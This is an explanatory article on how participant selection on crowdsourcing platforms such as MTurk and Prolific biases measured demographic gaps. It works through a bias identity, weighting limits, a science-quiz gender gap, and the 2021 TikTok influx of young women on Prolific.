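# Sampling bias in online judgement studies and the demographic differences they measure

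## How the choice of participants can change a difference between groups

In online judgement studies, people who volunteer over the internet judge, for example, whether a headline is true, whether a video is genuine, whether a post is offensive, or which of two AI answers is better. Researchers often compare the scores of demographic groups. In a typical report, they might state that people over 60 judged 73% of the headlines correctly and people under 40 judged 70%, and conclude that older people judge headlines better than younger people.

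The conclusion is about all the older and younger people in a country, but only a few of them took the test. The group gap in the population is the average score that all older people would get minus the average that all younger people would get. The group gap in the sample is the same difference among the people who took part. The two gaps differ partly by chance, and a larger sample reduces that error. They can also differ because of selection bias, which is error that arises because the people in the data differ from the population the conclusion is about. Recruiting more people in the same way does not reduce selection bias.

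### Where the participants come from

The standard protection against selection bias is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (West, Little and colleagues, 2020) explains that random selection makes a sample resemble the population on average in every trait, including those that nobody measured. But probability sampling is slow and expensive, and fewer people now answer when a survey organisation contacts them.

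Most online judgement studies use cheaper sources of participants. A crowdsourcing platform is a site where people choose paid tasks from a list; Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific are the best known in research. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys and are invited to particular studies by the panel company. Both sources produce nonprobability samples, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) defines as samples where nobody knows the chance that a given member of the population will be included. To measure the error in such a sample, researchers compare it with a benchmark, a trusted outside figure from a probability sample or an official record. For older Americans, the benchmark is often the Health and Retirement Study, a large national probability sample.

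Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) point out in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* that crowdsourcing platforms recruit annotators, the people who label or rate material for AI systems, much as opt-in surveys recruit respondents. A survey estimates what share of a population holds a view, whereas annotators supply examples from which a model learns to label new material. But a researcher who reports that younger annotators rate posts as more offensive than older annotators do is making a claim about younger and older people in general, and who chose to take part can bias that result just as it can in a survey.

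### The stages of selection

A 70-year-old American woman's answers reach the results only if she gets through six stages. At each stage, how easily people her age get through may depend on their skill.

A participant in an online study needs internet access. The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), estimated that 6 billion people were online and 2.2 billion were not. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *7% of Americans don’t use the internet. Who are they?* (2021) reported that 25% of adults aged 65 and over never went online, a far higher share than among younger adults.

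An older person then has to join a platform, which few people of her age do. CloudResearch reports in *Recruiting Older Adults Online* that, of the more than 200,000 MTurk workers in its database, 67.1% were between 18 and 40 and only 5.8% were over 60. Munger, Luca and colleagues found that every subject they recruited through MTurk was above a level of digital literacy that many internet users fall below. Low digital literacy is much more common among older people, so recruiting through MTurk excludes a larger share of them. To test whether the older people who do take part resemble the rest of their generation, *How Do Older Adults Recruited Using MTurk Differ* (2021) compared them with participants in the Health and Retirement Study. The two groups differed substantially, most of all in verbal fluency and analogical reasoning, both of which could plausibly affect how well someone judges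 a headline.

On a crowdsourcing platform, participants then choose the task from a list, so its title, length and pay influence who takes part. The same MTurk study varied the pay, and filling the sample took between 138 and 485 extra hours at the lowest rate. Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, argue that long, repetitive experiments put off people with many symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, who know from experience that they will dislike such tasks.

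Screening comes before or at the start of the task. Researchers on MTurk often admit only workers with a record of approved work; the experiments in *Using mixture modeling to examine differences in perceptual decision-making* required an approval rate of at least 95%. Annotation projects for language tasks go further, commonly keeping only workers who pass an initial quiz or do well on test items with known answers, according to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) in *The Science of Data Collection*. When a study measures accuracy of judgement, such a quiz selects participants for that same accuracy.

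A participant also has to finish the study, and paid online participants are less likely to. In *Using mixture modeling*, more of the MTurk workers dropped out than of the students and local residents who did the same experiments. Researchers then exclude some responses, mainly to remove bogus respondents, meaning people or programs that answer without sincerity or attention, usually to collect the reward. The number excluded varies a great deal between studies. *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors*, a health survey on MTurk, began with 1,086 questionnaires and kept 984, after dropping 25 for duplicate internet addresses, 65 because the worker had not finished and 12 for a failed attention check. *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts* started with 203 students and kept 138, and 50 of the losses were for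 failed attention checks. Siritzky and colleagues point out that these checks also remove people who are low in conscientiousness, so researchers who study that trait, as they did, lose part of its range.

### The error in one group's average

A short formula connects all these stages to the error. Give every member of one group a score, the share of headlines that the person judges correctly or would judge correctly if tested. Let participation equal 1 for anyone whose answers end up in the data and 0 for everyone else. The participants' average is then the sum of score times participation over the whole group, divided by the number of participants. Divide top and bottom by the size of the group:

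sample mean = average of (score × participation) ÷ participation rate

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that is the average of (score × participation) minus the population mean times the participation rate. Putting this into the line above gives

sample mean − population mean = covariance of score and participation ÷ participation rate

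This is exact for any sample. If high scorers are more likely to take part, the covariance is positive and the sample mean is too high. If taking part is unrelated to the score, the covariance and the error are both zero, even if very few people take part.

Kawano and colleagues present the same identity in the form that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave it in 2018. The error is the product of the correlation between participation and score, the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the participation rate, and the standard deviation of the scores. The middle factor grows as participation falls, reaching about 10 at a participation rate of 1%, so even a correlation too small to notice can cause a substantial error. In their example, 3 million people out of a population of 300 million take part, and participation correlates with the answer at 0.005. The estimate is then about as accurate as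 one from a perfectly random sample of 400. Probability sampling works because random selection keeps the correlation close to zero, which volunteering does not guarantee.

The correlation between taking part and the answer given varies by question, so the same sample can be accurate on one question and wrong on another. Tourangeau, in *Science and survey management*, reports a reanalysis of 955 estimates of nonresponse bias from earlier studies. Differences between surveys accounted for only 21 to 40% of the variation in bias, and the rest was between estimates from the same survey. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the 2024 US presidential election, where the average correlation across states was well away from zero for support for Donald Trump and very close to zero for support for Kamala Harris. A sample may therefore give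 the right age gap for one kind of judgement and the wrong one for another.

### The error in the gap

The group gap is one mean minus another, so its error is one error minus another:

error in the gap = (older covariance ÷ older participation rate) − (younger covariance ÷ younger participation rate)

If the two errors are equal they cancel. Both averages can be badly wrong and the gap between them exactly right.

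Suppose a country has 100,000 older and 100,000 younger people. In each group, half are careful judges, who get 80% of headlines right, and half are careless judges, who get 60% right, so both groups average 70%. Among younger people, 3% join the study regardless of skill, which gives 1,500 careful and 1,500 careless participants, who average 70%. Among older people, 2% of the careful judges and 1% of the careless ones join, which gives 1,000 careful and 500 careless participants, who average 73.3%. The study would show older people to be better judges by 3.3 points, a difference created entirely by who joined.

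The identity gives the same answer. For older people, the average of score times participation is 1.1 points, the participation rate is 1.5%, and the population mean times that rate is 1.05 points. The covariance is therefore 0.05 points, and dividing it by 0.015 gives an error of 3.3 points. The correlation between skill and participation is only about 0.04. If both joining rates for older people were ten times higher, ten times as many would take part, but the error would be the same because it depends on the ratio between the two rates.

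The effect on the gap depends on the joining rates and on the mix of careful and careless people. In the table, the scores are still 80% and 60%, and each gap is the older group's score minus the younger group's, in percentage points.

| Effect on the gap | Share who are careful (older / younger) | Joining rate of careful to careless (older / younger) | True gap | Sample gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
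| Created | 50% / 50% | 2:1 / 1:1 | 0 | +3.3 |
| Created, with errors adding up | 50% / 50% | 2:1 / 1:2 | 0 | +6.7 |
| Correct | 50% / 50% | 2:1 / 2:1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden | 67% / 50% | 1:1 / 2:1 | +3.3 | 0 |
| Reversed | 60% / 50% | 1:1 / 2:1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Shrunk | 50% / 90% | 2:1 / 2:1 | −8.0 | −5.6 |

The shrunken gap is the least obvious case, because careful people join at twice the rate of careless people in both age groups. Nine in ten of the younger people are already careful, so overrepresenting careful people raises their average by only 0.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the older group. *Big data, big problems* (2021) works through a related example, a vaccine survey in which one group is half as likely to respond as the other. The response rates stay fixed, but the correlation between responding and being vaccinated changes as more people get the vaccine. The errors in two groups'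 averages can therefore differ even when careful and careless people join at the same rates in both groups.

Astral Codex Ten's *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life* (2022), a blog essay defending online surveys, argues that selection is fatal for polls but only sometimes a problem for correlations, and that laboratory psychology has always relied on students and other volunteers. A group gap is a kind of correlation, between membership of a group and a score. The essay is right that errors can cancel in a gap, which they can't do in a single average, but they cancel, at least partly, only when selection shifts both groups' averages in the same direction. When selection affects one group only, the error in the gap is as large as the error in that group's average. When it shifts the two averages in opposite directions, the error in the gap is larger than the error in either average.

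West and colleagues tested whether relationships between variables hold in a volunteer sample. They compared 1,829 people aged 50 and over, who had volunteered through Facebook for a genetic study, with a benchmark, the Health and Retirement Study. They used polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic influences on a trait. The volunteers' average height was about an inch too low, but the relationship between height and its polygenic score was almost exactly right, at 0.82 per unit of the score against 0.80 in the benchmark. For college degrees the relationship changed sign, with a higher polygenic score going with fewer degrees among the volunteers (−0.12) but more in the benchmark (+0.09). West and colleagues judged the bias small overall, and most of the relationships they tested held, but the volunteers' data alone would not have shown which one had changed sign.

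### Composition shift and differential selection

A composition shift is a change in how many members of each group take part, and it does not necessarily distort the measured difference between groups. Differential selection affects which members take part. It occurs when selection on the measured trait is stronger in one group than in another, and it always distorts the difference.

In the example, suppose that half of the older participants leave the platform for reasons unrelated to skill. The sample becomes much younger, but its older members still average 73.3%. The gap is still 3.3 points, although the estimate is noisier because it is based on fewer people. Changing the proportions of the groups changes the average of the whole sample, but it changes the gap only if the people who arrive or leave differ in skill from the rest of their own group.

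A table of participants' ages and genders is therefore little help in judging whether a measured gap is sound. The students whom *Negative interpretation bias* excluded were more likely to be Black or Middle Eastern than those it kept, but did not differ significantly in age or gender. This shows that the exclusions changed the sample's racial composition, but not whether the Black students who stayed scored differently from those who were excluded. Nor does the result for gender show that the exclusions left a gender gap in scores unchanged. CloudResearch's 5.8% also describes composition, though it gives some reason for suspicion because when very few members of a group take part, they can differ more from the rest of the group. Direct evidence of differential selection requires a comparison within one group, such as that of older MTurk workers with the Health and Retirement Study, and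 the same comparison within the other group.

Whether a sampling bias is a composition shift or differential selection depends on which groups are being compared. If fewer people without a degree take part, that is a composition shift in a comparison of graduates with non-graduates. In a comparison of age groups, it may be differential selection, because it can change which older people are in the sample more than it changes which younger people are.

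### What weighting by age can and cannot repair

Researchers usually correct an unbalanced sample by post-stratification, which means weighting participants so that the shares of chosen groups match those in the population. Older people make up half of the imagined country but only 1,500 of its 4,500 participants. Post-stratification by age gives each older participant a weight of 1.5 and each younger participant a weight of 0.75.

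Everyone within an age group gets the same weight, so the averages stay at 73.3% for older participants and 70% for younger ones, and the false gap of 3.3 points remains. Weighting also makes the average for the whole sample less accurate. It rises from 71.1% to 71.7%, when the true figure is 70%, because the weights give more influence to the older group, whose members are unrepresentative.

Weighting could correct the gap if it used a characteristic that distinguishes careful from careless people within each age group. Education is a common candidate. In *Lying to your doctor*, an age comparison on Prolific, the age groups also differed in education and ethnicity. Of the older participants, 28% had a postgraduate or professional degree and 93% were white, compared with 13% and 58% of the younger ones. Some of this may reflect real differences between the generations. To find out how much,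 a researcher would need benchmark figures for education and ethnicity at each age. They could then weight each age group to match those figures.

Schnell, Noack and Torregroza (2017) note that all the standard weighting methods assume that the variables the researcher observed adequately explain who is missing. If careful older graduates join more readily than careless older graduates, weighting by education leaves part of the error in place. According to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, machine learning researchers typically do not correct for unrepresentative annotators, partly because large projects collect only about three labels for each item, too few to represent a population. When no benchmark exists for the score itself, a researcher can still calculate bounds on the gap between groups, or the amount of differential selection that would reduce the gap to zero (its tipping point).

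### Why experiments on the same people are safer

Many online studies compare treatments as well as groups, and the same sample can suit one comparison better than the other. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of the 1,500 older participants from the earlier example, two thirds of whom are careful, and gives half of them a short lesson in checking sources. Each half will contain roughly 500 careful and 250 careless people. If the lesson adds 5 points to everybody's score, the people who had it average 78.3% and the others 73.3%. This difference of 5 points is correct for the whole older population, because the excess of careful volunteers is split equally between the halves and cancels out.

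Studies can't randomly assign people's age or gender. Each group enters the sample through its own version of the six selection stages, so selection bias cancels out of the difference between two groups only if it shifts both averages by the same amount.

Random assignment can give the correct average effect for the people in an experiment but the wrong one for the population. For example, if a lesson adds 9 points for careless people and nothing for careful ones, its average effect is 4.5 points in a population where half the people are careless, but only 3 points in a sample where a third are. When selection differs by age, it can also distort the difference between the lesson's effects on older and younger people.

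Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* that random assignment is also harder to carry out on a crowdsourcing platform than in a laboratory. Researchers often post each condition as a separate task, so workers may choose the task they prefer, and those who have already done one condition may come back for another. When people can choose their condition, a comparison of treatments is open to the same error as a comparison of age groups.

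## A science quiz on Mechanical Turk in which the gender gap shrank

A gap between two groups can shrink when a sample overrepresents good judges from both. Cooper and Farid (2016), in *Does the Sun revolve around the Earth?*, found that the gender gap on MTurk was about a quarter as large as in a national probability sample. Their data also show that weighting by demographics can do little to correct such an error.

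### The quiz and its benchmark

Around 2014, Cooper and Farid asked 1,014 American MTurk workers seven science questions from the 2012 General Social Survey, a long-running, mostly in-person survey of a probability sample of American adults. Six were true-or-false statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". The seventh was whether the Earth goes around the Sun or the Sun around the Earth.

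Workers saw the task listed on MTurk as "Thirteen Question Quiz". It was open to adults in the United States with at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%, and it paid $0.50 whatever the score. Besides the science questions, three questions asked for gender, age and education, and three were control questions that anyone paying attention would get right, such as whether there are five hours in a day.

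Cooper and Farid excluded 23 of the 1,037 workers who completed the task for leaving a question blank or getting a control question wrong. Random clicking can hardly explain the results. A random clicker would get all three control questions right one time in eight, so even if all 23 were clicking at random, only about three more random clickers would have passed.

MTurk workers got 90% of the science questions right on average, against 65% in the benchmark. About one in four people in the benchmark did not know that the Earth goes around the Sun, compared with one in 25 on MTurk. All three gaps between groups were smaller on MTurk.

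| Groups compared | Benchmark scores | Benchmark gap | MTurk scores | MTurk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 72% / 57% | 15 points | 91% / 87% | 4 points |
| Aged 44 or under / over 44 | 67% / 63% | 4 points | 90% / 90% | 0 |
| College degree / no degree | 78% / 57% | 21 points | 92% / 88% | 4 points |

Women on MTurk scored 30 points higher than women in the benchmark, while men scored only 19 points higher than their counterparts, so the gender gap was 11 points smaller on MTurk. A researcher with only the MTurk data would have concluded that men and women know almost the same amount of science and that age makes no difference.

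### Why weighting barely changed the result

The MTurk sample had more men than the benchmark (58% against 49%), far more people aged 44 or under (85% against 48%) and more graduates (47% against 30%). Cooper and Farid weighted the workers to correct for this. For sex, age and education, they divided the share of the worker's group in the benchmark by its share in the MTurk sample, then multiplied the three ratios. A man over 44 without a degree got a weight of 49/58 × 52/15 × 70/53, or about 3.9. A woman of 44 or under with a degree got about 0.44, so the man counted almost nine times as much.

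These large weights moved the average from 90% to 89%. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest group averages. Since women on MTurk scored 87% and men 91%, weighting by gender alone could not have brought the average below 87%. For the same reason, weighting by education alone could not have brought it below 88%, or by age alone below 90%. Nearly all of the 25-point difference from the benchmark was between people in the same demographic group, such as women on MTurk and other women, or graduates on MTurk and other graduates.

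Multiplying the three ratios is exact only if gender, age and education are unrelated to one another in each sample. Weighting by the eight combinations of the three would have been safer, but it seems unlikely to have accounted for the other 24 points. Cooper and Farid applied the weights only to the average scores and reported the gender gap unweighted.

Weighting on more characteristics doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three opt-in panels with three panels recruited from random samples of addresses, with about 5,000 people surveyed in each. Pew weighted every sample on 12 variables, including internet use and civic participation, and compared the answers with 27 benchmarks. The opt-in samples were still only about half as accurate as the others.

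### How much of the change is a ceiling effect

Nobody can score more than 100%, so a group already near the top has little room to pull ahead, which is called a ceiling effect. Women on MTurk got 87% right, so even if every man had answered every question correctly, the gap would have been only 13 points, smaller than the benchmark's gap of 15.

The odds of a correct answer, meaning the share right divided by the share wrong, have no such limit. In the benchmark they were 72/28, or 2.57, for men and 57/43, or 1.33, for women. Dividing the men's odds by the women's gives an odds ratio of 1.94. On MTurk the odds were 91/9 for men and 87/13 for women, an odds ratio of 1.51. The ratio fell, but by much less than the drop in the gap from 15 points to 4 suggests. If it had stayed at 1.94 while women scored 87%, men would have scored about 93% and the gap would have been 6 points. By this estimate,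 the ceiling accounts for about 9 of the 11 points by which the gap shrank.

Another reason to use odds here is that selection on knowledge leaves the odds ratio unchanged if it is equally strong among men and women, however high the scores go. If people who know the answer to a single question are *r* times as likely to end up in the sample as people who don't, the odds of a correct answer in the sample are *r* times the odds in the population. When *r* is the same for men and women, it cancels out of the odds ratio. Had selection been the only difference between the two surveys, *r* would have been about 3.9 for men and 5.0 for women. This would be differential selection, stronger among women but only by a factor of about 1.3.

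The gender gap hardly changed when measured as a ratio of mistakes. Women made 1.54 times as many as men in the benchmark and 1.44 times as many on MTurk. The ceiling explains less of the shrinkage in the education gap than in the gender gap. The odds ratio between graduates and non-graduates fell from 2.67 to 1.57, and if it had not fallen, the education gap on MTurk would have been about 7 points instead of 4.

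All of these odds are approximate because they come from averages over seven questions of unequal difficulty. The National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions, by respondent characteristic* (2020) gives the 2018 General Social Survey results for each question. On the same seven questions, men averaged 68% correct and women 57%, an odds ratio of 1.58. The odds ratios for individual questions range from 1.36 (moving continents) to 2.68 (lasers), with a geometric mean of 1.68.

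Chance could account for some of the remaining change. If each worker's seven answers were independent, the 4-point gap on MTurk would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, which puts a 6-point gap just outside the range. The real margin is probably wider, since someone who misses one question is likely to miss others. Selection may therefore have been equally strong among men and women, with the ceiling causing the rest of the change.

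### Differences between the two questionnaires

The General Social Survey interview lasted about 90 minutes, with an interviewer asking the questions aloud. The MTurk quiz took about two minutes on a screen. Cooper and Farid accept that these differences may have raised the workers' scores, regardless of who the workers were.

The answer options also differed. The National Science Board counts "don't know" as a wrong answer, whereas the MTurk quiz offered only two choices, so a worker who didn't know the answer would guess right half the time. If everyone in the benchmark who missed a question had said "don't know", making them guess instead would have raised men's scores from 72% to 86% and women's from 57% to 78.5%, halving the gap to 7.5 points without any selection. Some of them actually gave a wrong answer, so the effect must be smaller. Even in the extreme case, both men and women would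 score well below their MTurk counterparts.

Some of the benchmark gap may also arise because women say "don't know" more readily than men. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* describes an experiment in which people took a multiple-choice history test. Everyone answered every question when wrong answers carried no penalty. When there was a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well. *Gender and Political Expression among International Relations Scholars and the Public* (2025) reports that even among professional scholars of international relations, women say "don't know" more often in surveys. If the same happens in the General Social Survey, the 15-point gap overstates the difference in knowledge.

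It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a gender gap also appears in a probability sample that answered in writing. Pew Research Center's *A Look at What the Public Knows and Does Not Know About Science* (2015) reports a quiz that a national panel took mostly online. The quiz asked for best guesses and had no "don't know" option, and men still did better on topics in the physical sciences. Before the quiz, Pew Research Center (2015) had asked panel members a separate question about the most common source of electricity in the United States. It randomly assigned half to answer by telephone and half online, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

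On other questions, the interview method matters a great deal. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Mode Effects in Online Knowledge Surveys* (2023) compared two probability samples that were asked the same questions about the American constitution. Of the people interviewed by telephone, 47% could name all three branches of government, compared with 72% of those surveyed online. This 25-point difference is as large as the one between the General Social Survey and MTurk, though neither Annenberg sample came from a crowdsourcing platform.

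Looking up the answers was part of the reason. In a later online experiment with 1,004 people, the Annenberg researchers asked a random half to promise not to use outside sources. In that half, 63% named all three branches of government, compared with 72% of the rest. Men and women were about equally likely to show signs of searching, but equal searching can still shrink a gap because the group with more wrong answers has more to correct.

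Cooper and Farid think it unlikely that their workers looked up answers. Pay did not depend on the score, and workers took an average of two minutes to answer 13 questions. That is less than ten seconds per question, which leaves little time for searching, though a few people may still have done so. They also cite *Common (Mis)Beliefs about Memory* (Simons and Chabris, 2012), which found similar rates of false beliefs about memory in telephone and MTurk surveys. This is some evidence against widespread searching, but it also means that MTurk workers were not better informed than telephone respondents on every subject.

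The comparison shows that a researcher who took the MTurk gap as an estimate of the national gap would have been far off, and that weighting would not have revealed the error. It doesn't show how much of the error came from who took part. To find out, someone would have to give the same written quiz, with the same answer options, to a probability sample. This has become easier, since *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* notes that some respondents completed the General Social Survey on the web in 2022 and 2024. In NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS Release 1*, the survey's team flagged its vocabulary test as likely to give different results on the web and in person, but had not yet assessed the science questions.

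### Standard questions as a check

Cooper and Farid recommend that researchers who study knowledge or attitudes on MTurk include a few related questions from standard surveys, for which the population's answers are already available. Seven such questions took their workers about a minute. A researcher comparing how well men and women judge science headlines, for instance, could add the seven questions and compare each group's score with that group's benchmark. If men and women both scored far above their benchmarks, and by different amounts, the gap in headline scores would be suspect too.

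The check works only if the added questions resemble the task. The choice of questions can change which group scores higher. In the National Science Board's 2018 figures, women did better than men on two questions that were not in the MTurk quiz: whether the father's gene decides a baby's sex (67% against 49% correct) and whether antibiotics kill viruses (54% against 44%).

A researcher also needs a recent benchmark with matching wording. On the seven questions, the benchmark gap between men and women was 15 points in 2012 and 11 in 2018. The National Science Board's *Correct answers to trend questions about basic scientific facts, by respondent characteristic* (2020) reports gaps of 10 and 6 points for the same years on a nine-question scale. NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* reports that the 2012 survey gave each half of its respondents a different version of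 the question on the origin of the universe, so even a single year can have two benchmarks for what looks like one question.

### MTurk after 2014

MTurk workers did not keep their reputation for being unusually knowledgeable and attentive. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Among people recruited in 2024 through Prolific and Connect, a newer platform run by CloudResearch, those who agreed with one statement usually disagreed with the other. On MTurk, over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, so people who agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite. Common attention checks did not solve the problem, and neither did admitting only workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, a stricter rule than Cooper and Farid's.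 The two MTurk samples were 77% and 81% men.

Careless answers lower the average score and knowledgeable volunteers raise it, so the two errors can cancel out. If five in every eight of Cooper and Farid's workers, men and women alike, had answered the science questions at random, the average would have been 65%, the same as the benchmark, but the gender gap would have been only 1.5 points. Checking the average alone would have missed the problem, so men's and women's scores have to be checked separately.

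Nobody can repeat the quiz on its original platform, because Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026. No one seems to have repeated the seven questions on Prolific or Connect and reported the scores by gender. The nearest recent work is *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, which compared 13,053 people from nine sources. Samples filled by demographic quotas came closer to a national benchmark, including on attitudes, but their members answered less carefully. Two simple attention checks at the start improved answer quality without making the samples less representative.

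## The sudden arrival of young women on Prolific in 2021

The demographics of a crowdsourcing platform can change within days. In July 2021 a recent high-school graduate, Sarah Frank, posted a TikTok video recommending Prolific as a way to earn extra money, and it drew more than 4 million views. In *We recently went viral on TikTok*, a post on Prolific's blog, Charalambides (2021) estimated that about 30,000 people signed up as a result, mostly women in their twenties. His charts of submissions by age and gender show a shift towards young women after 24 July.

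Prolific's co-founder Phelim Bradley estimated that about 4,600 studies were disrupted, around a third of those active at the time, according to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021). He expected researchers to be able to salvage the vast majority. So many studies were exposed because Prolific balanced samples by gender or age only when a researcher asked for it, and studies with no filters accepted whoever arrived first.

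Prolific apologised and credited its fees to researchers whose studies had fewer than 25% men. It also made its representative samples free for a while and added a temporary filter for participants' joining dates. The 25% rule considered only the proportion of men, so a study with 30% men got no credit even if most of its women were newcomers who answered differently from other women.

### How large the shift was

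Reports of the episode give shares of women from 60% to 91%, because they measure different things. Futurism collected most of them.

| Share of women | What the figure measures | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | All responses on Prolific before the video | Phelim Bradley |
| Up to 75% | All responses on Prolific, for a few days | Phelim Bradley |
| About 60% | All responses on Prolific some weeks later | Phelim Bradley |
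| "Maybe 85%" | Many of one laboratory's studies, where the average age was around 21 | A member of the Stanford Behavioral Lab |
| 91% | One study of 300 people, with a generic title and questions on money and social comparison | Sebastian Deri, a researcher |

Only Bradley's figures describe the whole platform. They include studies that admitted only men or already had quotas, so the share of women in studies without filters must have been higher than 75% at the peak. The 91% figure comes from a single study, whose researcher posted it because it was so strange. IFLScience's *Teenager's TikTok video accidentally led to thousands of scientific studies being disrupted* places the peak in early August, about two weeks after the video.

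The size of the influx is less certain. The Stanford lab member saw the American pool grow from 40,000 to 80,000, but Prolific attributed only 30,000 sign-ups in total to the video.

### When more women change the gender gap

Suppose that 60% of women and 50% of men approve of a policy, and that women are half of a sample. Overall approval is 55% and the gender gap is 10 points. In a pure composition shift, women might become 85% of the sample while the new women answer like those already in it. Overall approval would then rise to 58.5%, but the gap would still be 10 points.

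Now suppose that 70% of the newcomers approve and that newcomers make up three quarters of the women. The approval rate among women becomes 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 60 = 67.5%, and the gap grows to 17.5 points even though nobody has changed their mind.

| Sample | Women | Men | Gender gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 50% women | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 55% |
| 85% women, newcomers answer like other women | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 58.5% |
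| 85% women, three quarters of them newcomers who approve at 70% | 67.5% | 50% | 17.5 points | 64.9% |
| The same people, weighted to 50% women | 67.5% | 50% | 17.5 points | 58.8% |

Three quarters is a realistic estimate of the share of women participants who were newcomers. If all the newcomers were women and established men and women took part in equal numbers, newcomers would have made up two thirds of the women when women gave 75% of responses, and 82% of the women in a study that was 85% female.

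An influx moves a group's average by the newcomers' share of the group times the difference between the newcomers' average and that of established members. Here that is 0.75 × 10, or 7.5 points. The direction depends on how the newcomers answer. If they had approved at 45%, women would have averaged 48.75% and the gap would have reversed.

A researcher still needs a benchmark to tell which gap is closer to the truth. The women who were on Prolific before July 2021 were also self-selected, and the newcomers may have been more like women in general on some questions.

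The shift in composition also makes the estimated gap between women and men less precise. With 150 women and 150 men, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. With 255 women and 45 men, the margin is about 16 points, because the estimate for men is based on so few people.

An influx of young women can also create a false gap between age groups. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men approve of an action, whatever their age. If women become 90% of the participants under 30 while the older participants stay evenly split, approval will average 59% in the younger group and 55% in the older one, a gap of 4 points caused only by the extra women. Comparing younger women with older women, and younger men with older men, would remove the gap.

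### Newcomers on MTurk during the pandemic

Reports of the TikTok episode describe who the newcomers were but not how they answered. Arechar and Rand (2021) provide evidence of both for an earlier influx on MTurk. In *Turking in the time of COVID*, they analysed 15,539 responses to 23 studies that they ran between February and July 2020. When the United States introduced social distancing on 16 March, many people lost their jobs and some turned to online work. The share of new accounts in each study rose from 17% to 34%.

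Three weeks earlier, Arechar and Rand had happened to drop their usual entry requirements of at least 100 completed studies and 95% approval, which let them sort workers into three cohorts. The baseline cohort had joined their studies under those requirements. The second cohort joined without restrictions between 24 February and 15 March, and the third did so after 15 March.

The third cohort was less white than the other two and did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose intuitive answers are wrong. Its members were younger, more often male and more favourable to the Republican Party than those of the baseline cohort. These differences brought the sample closer to the national average, since MTurk workers had traditionally leaned Democratic.

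The new workers also gave worse data. Everyone in the baseline cohort correctly completed "dog is to puppy as cat is to", compared with 92% of the second cohort and 87% of the third. On the reflection test, 15% of the baseline cohort gave at least one answer that was neither correct nor the usual intuitive mistake, compared with 29% of the second cohort and 38% of the third.

Careless answers can make a sample look diverse, because someone who picks options at random may appear to be, say, a non-white Republican. Arechar and Rand therefore asked 744 people for their demographics a second time. The answers matched for 97% of the baseline cohort and 88% of the newest. Among people whose answers matched, the differences in age and party remained, but those in gender and ethnicity were no longer significant, perhaps because the sample was small. Few newcomers seemed to be answering everything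 at random.

The comparison between the second and third cohorts is more informative because both entered under the same rule, only weeks or months apart. The baseline cohort had also passed a test of experience and approval, so its differences from the newcomers reflect that test as well as the date of joining.

The entry rule also explains why a study of nearly all MTurk workers, which Arechar and Rand discuss, found no demographic change. Researchers who kept the usual restrictions would have excluded most newcomers at first, though a new account can meet such requirements within a few weeks.

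### What happened to gender gaps on MTurk

Aksoy, Chadd and colleagues (2021) measured gender gaps directly in *Behavioral Changes of MTurkers During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In late 2020 they gave 1,000 MTurk workers the same tasks that the economists Snowberg and Yariv had given 995 workers before the pandemic. In one task, participants divided 100 tokens between themselves and a stranger. Women gave about 29 tokens and men about 22 before the pandemic, compared with about 39 and 38 during it. The unrounded gap shrank from 7.4 tokens to 1.8.

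Women's share of the sample had risen from 50% to 58%, but that alone could not have changed the gap between men's and women's giving. Both gave more, and men's giving rose further. When Aksoy and colleagues adjusted for gender, age, ethnicity, education, income, employment and marital status, the estimated overall increase in giving shrank only from 13 tokens to 11. Most of the increase was therefore a difference between people with similar recorded characteristics.

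They conclude that gender differences in general were fewer and smaller during the pandemic, but the evidence varies by task. The gap in giving and the gap in self-rated willingness to take risks (from 0.80 to 0.16 on an 11-point scale) each fell by about three times the standard error of the change. The gap in willingness to compete fell from 8.9 points to 5.3, but the standard error of that change is about 4, so chance could easily explain it.

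There are at least three possible causes: different people had joined, the pandemic had changed how people behaved, or more workers were answering carelessly. Carelessness could have a larger effect than it seems. If half of the men and half of the women had named amounts that averaged 50 tokens regardless of their real preferences, men's average would have risen from 22 to 36 and women's from 29 to 39.5, which is close to what happened. Half seems too many, since only 12% of the workers failed the attention checks, though such checks miss some careless people. More encouragingly, a sample matched to the American population on age, income and gender had given 39 tokens before the pandemic. Without joining dates, the study can't separate these explanations.

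### How to detect an influx

A researcher can spot a surge in young women from a table of participants' ages and genders, but needs three more steps to find out whether the surge has changed a measured difference between groups.

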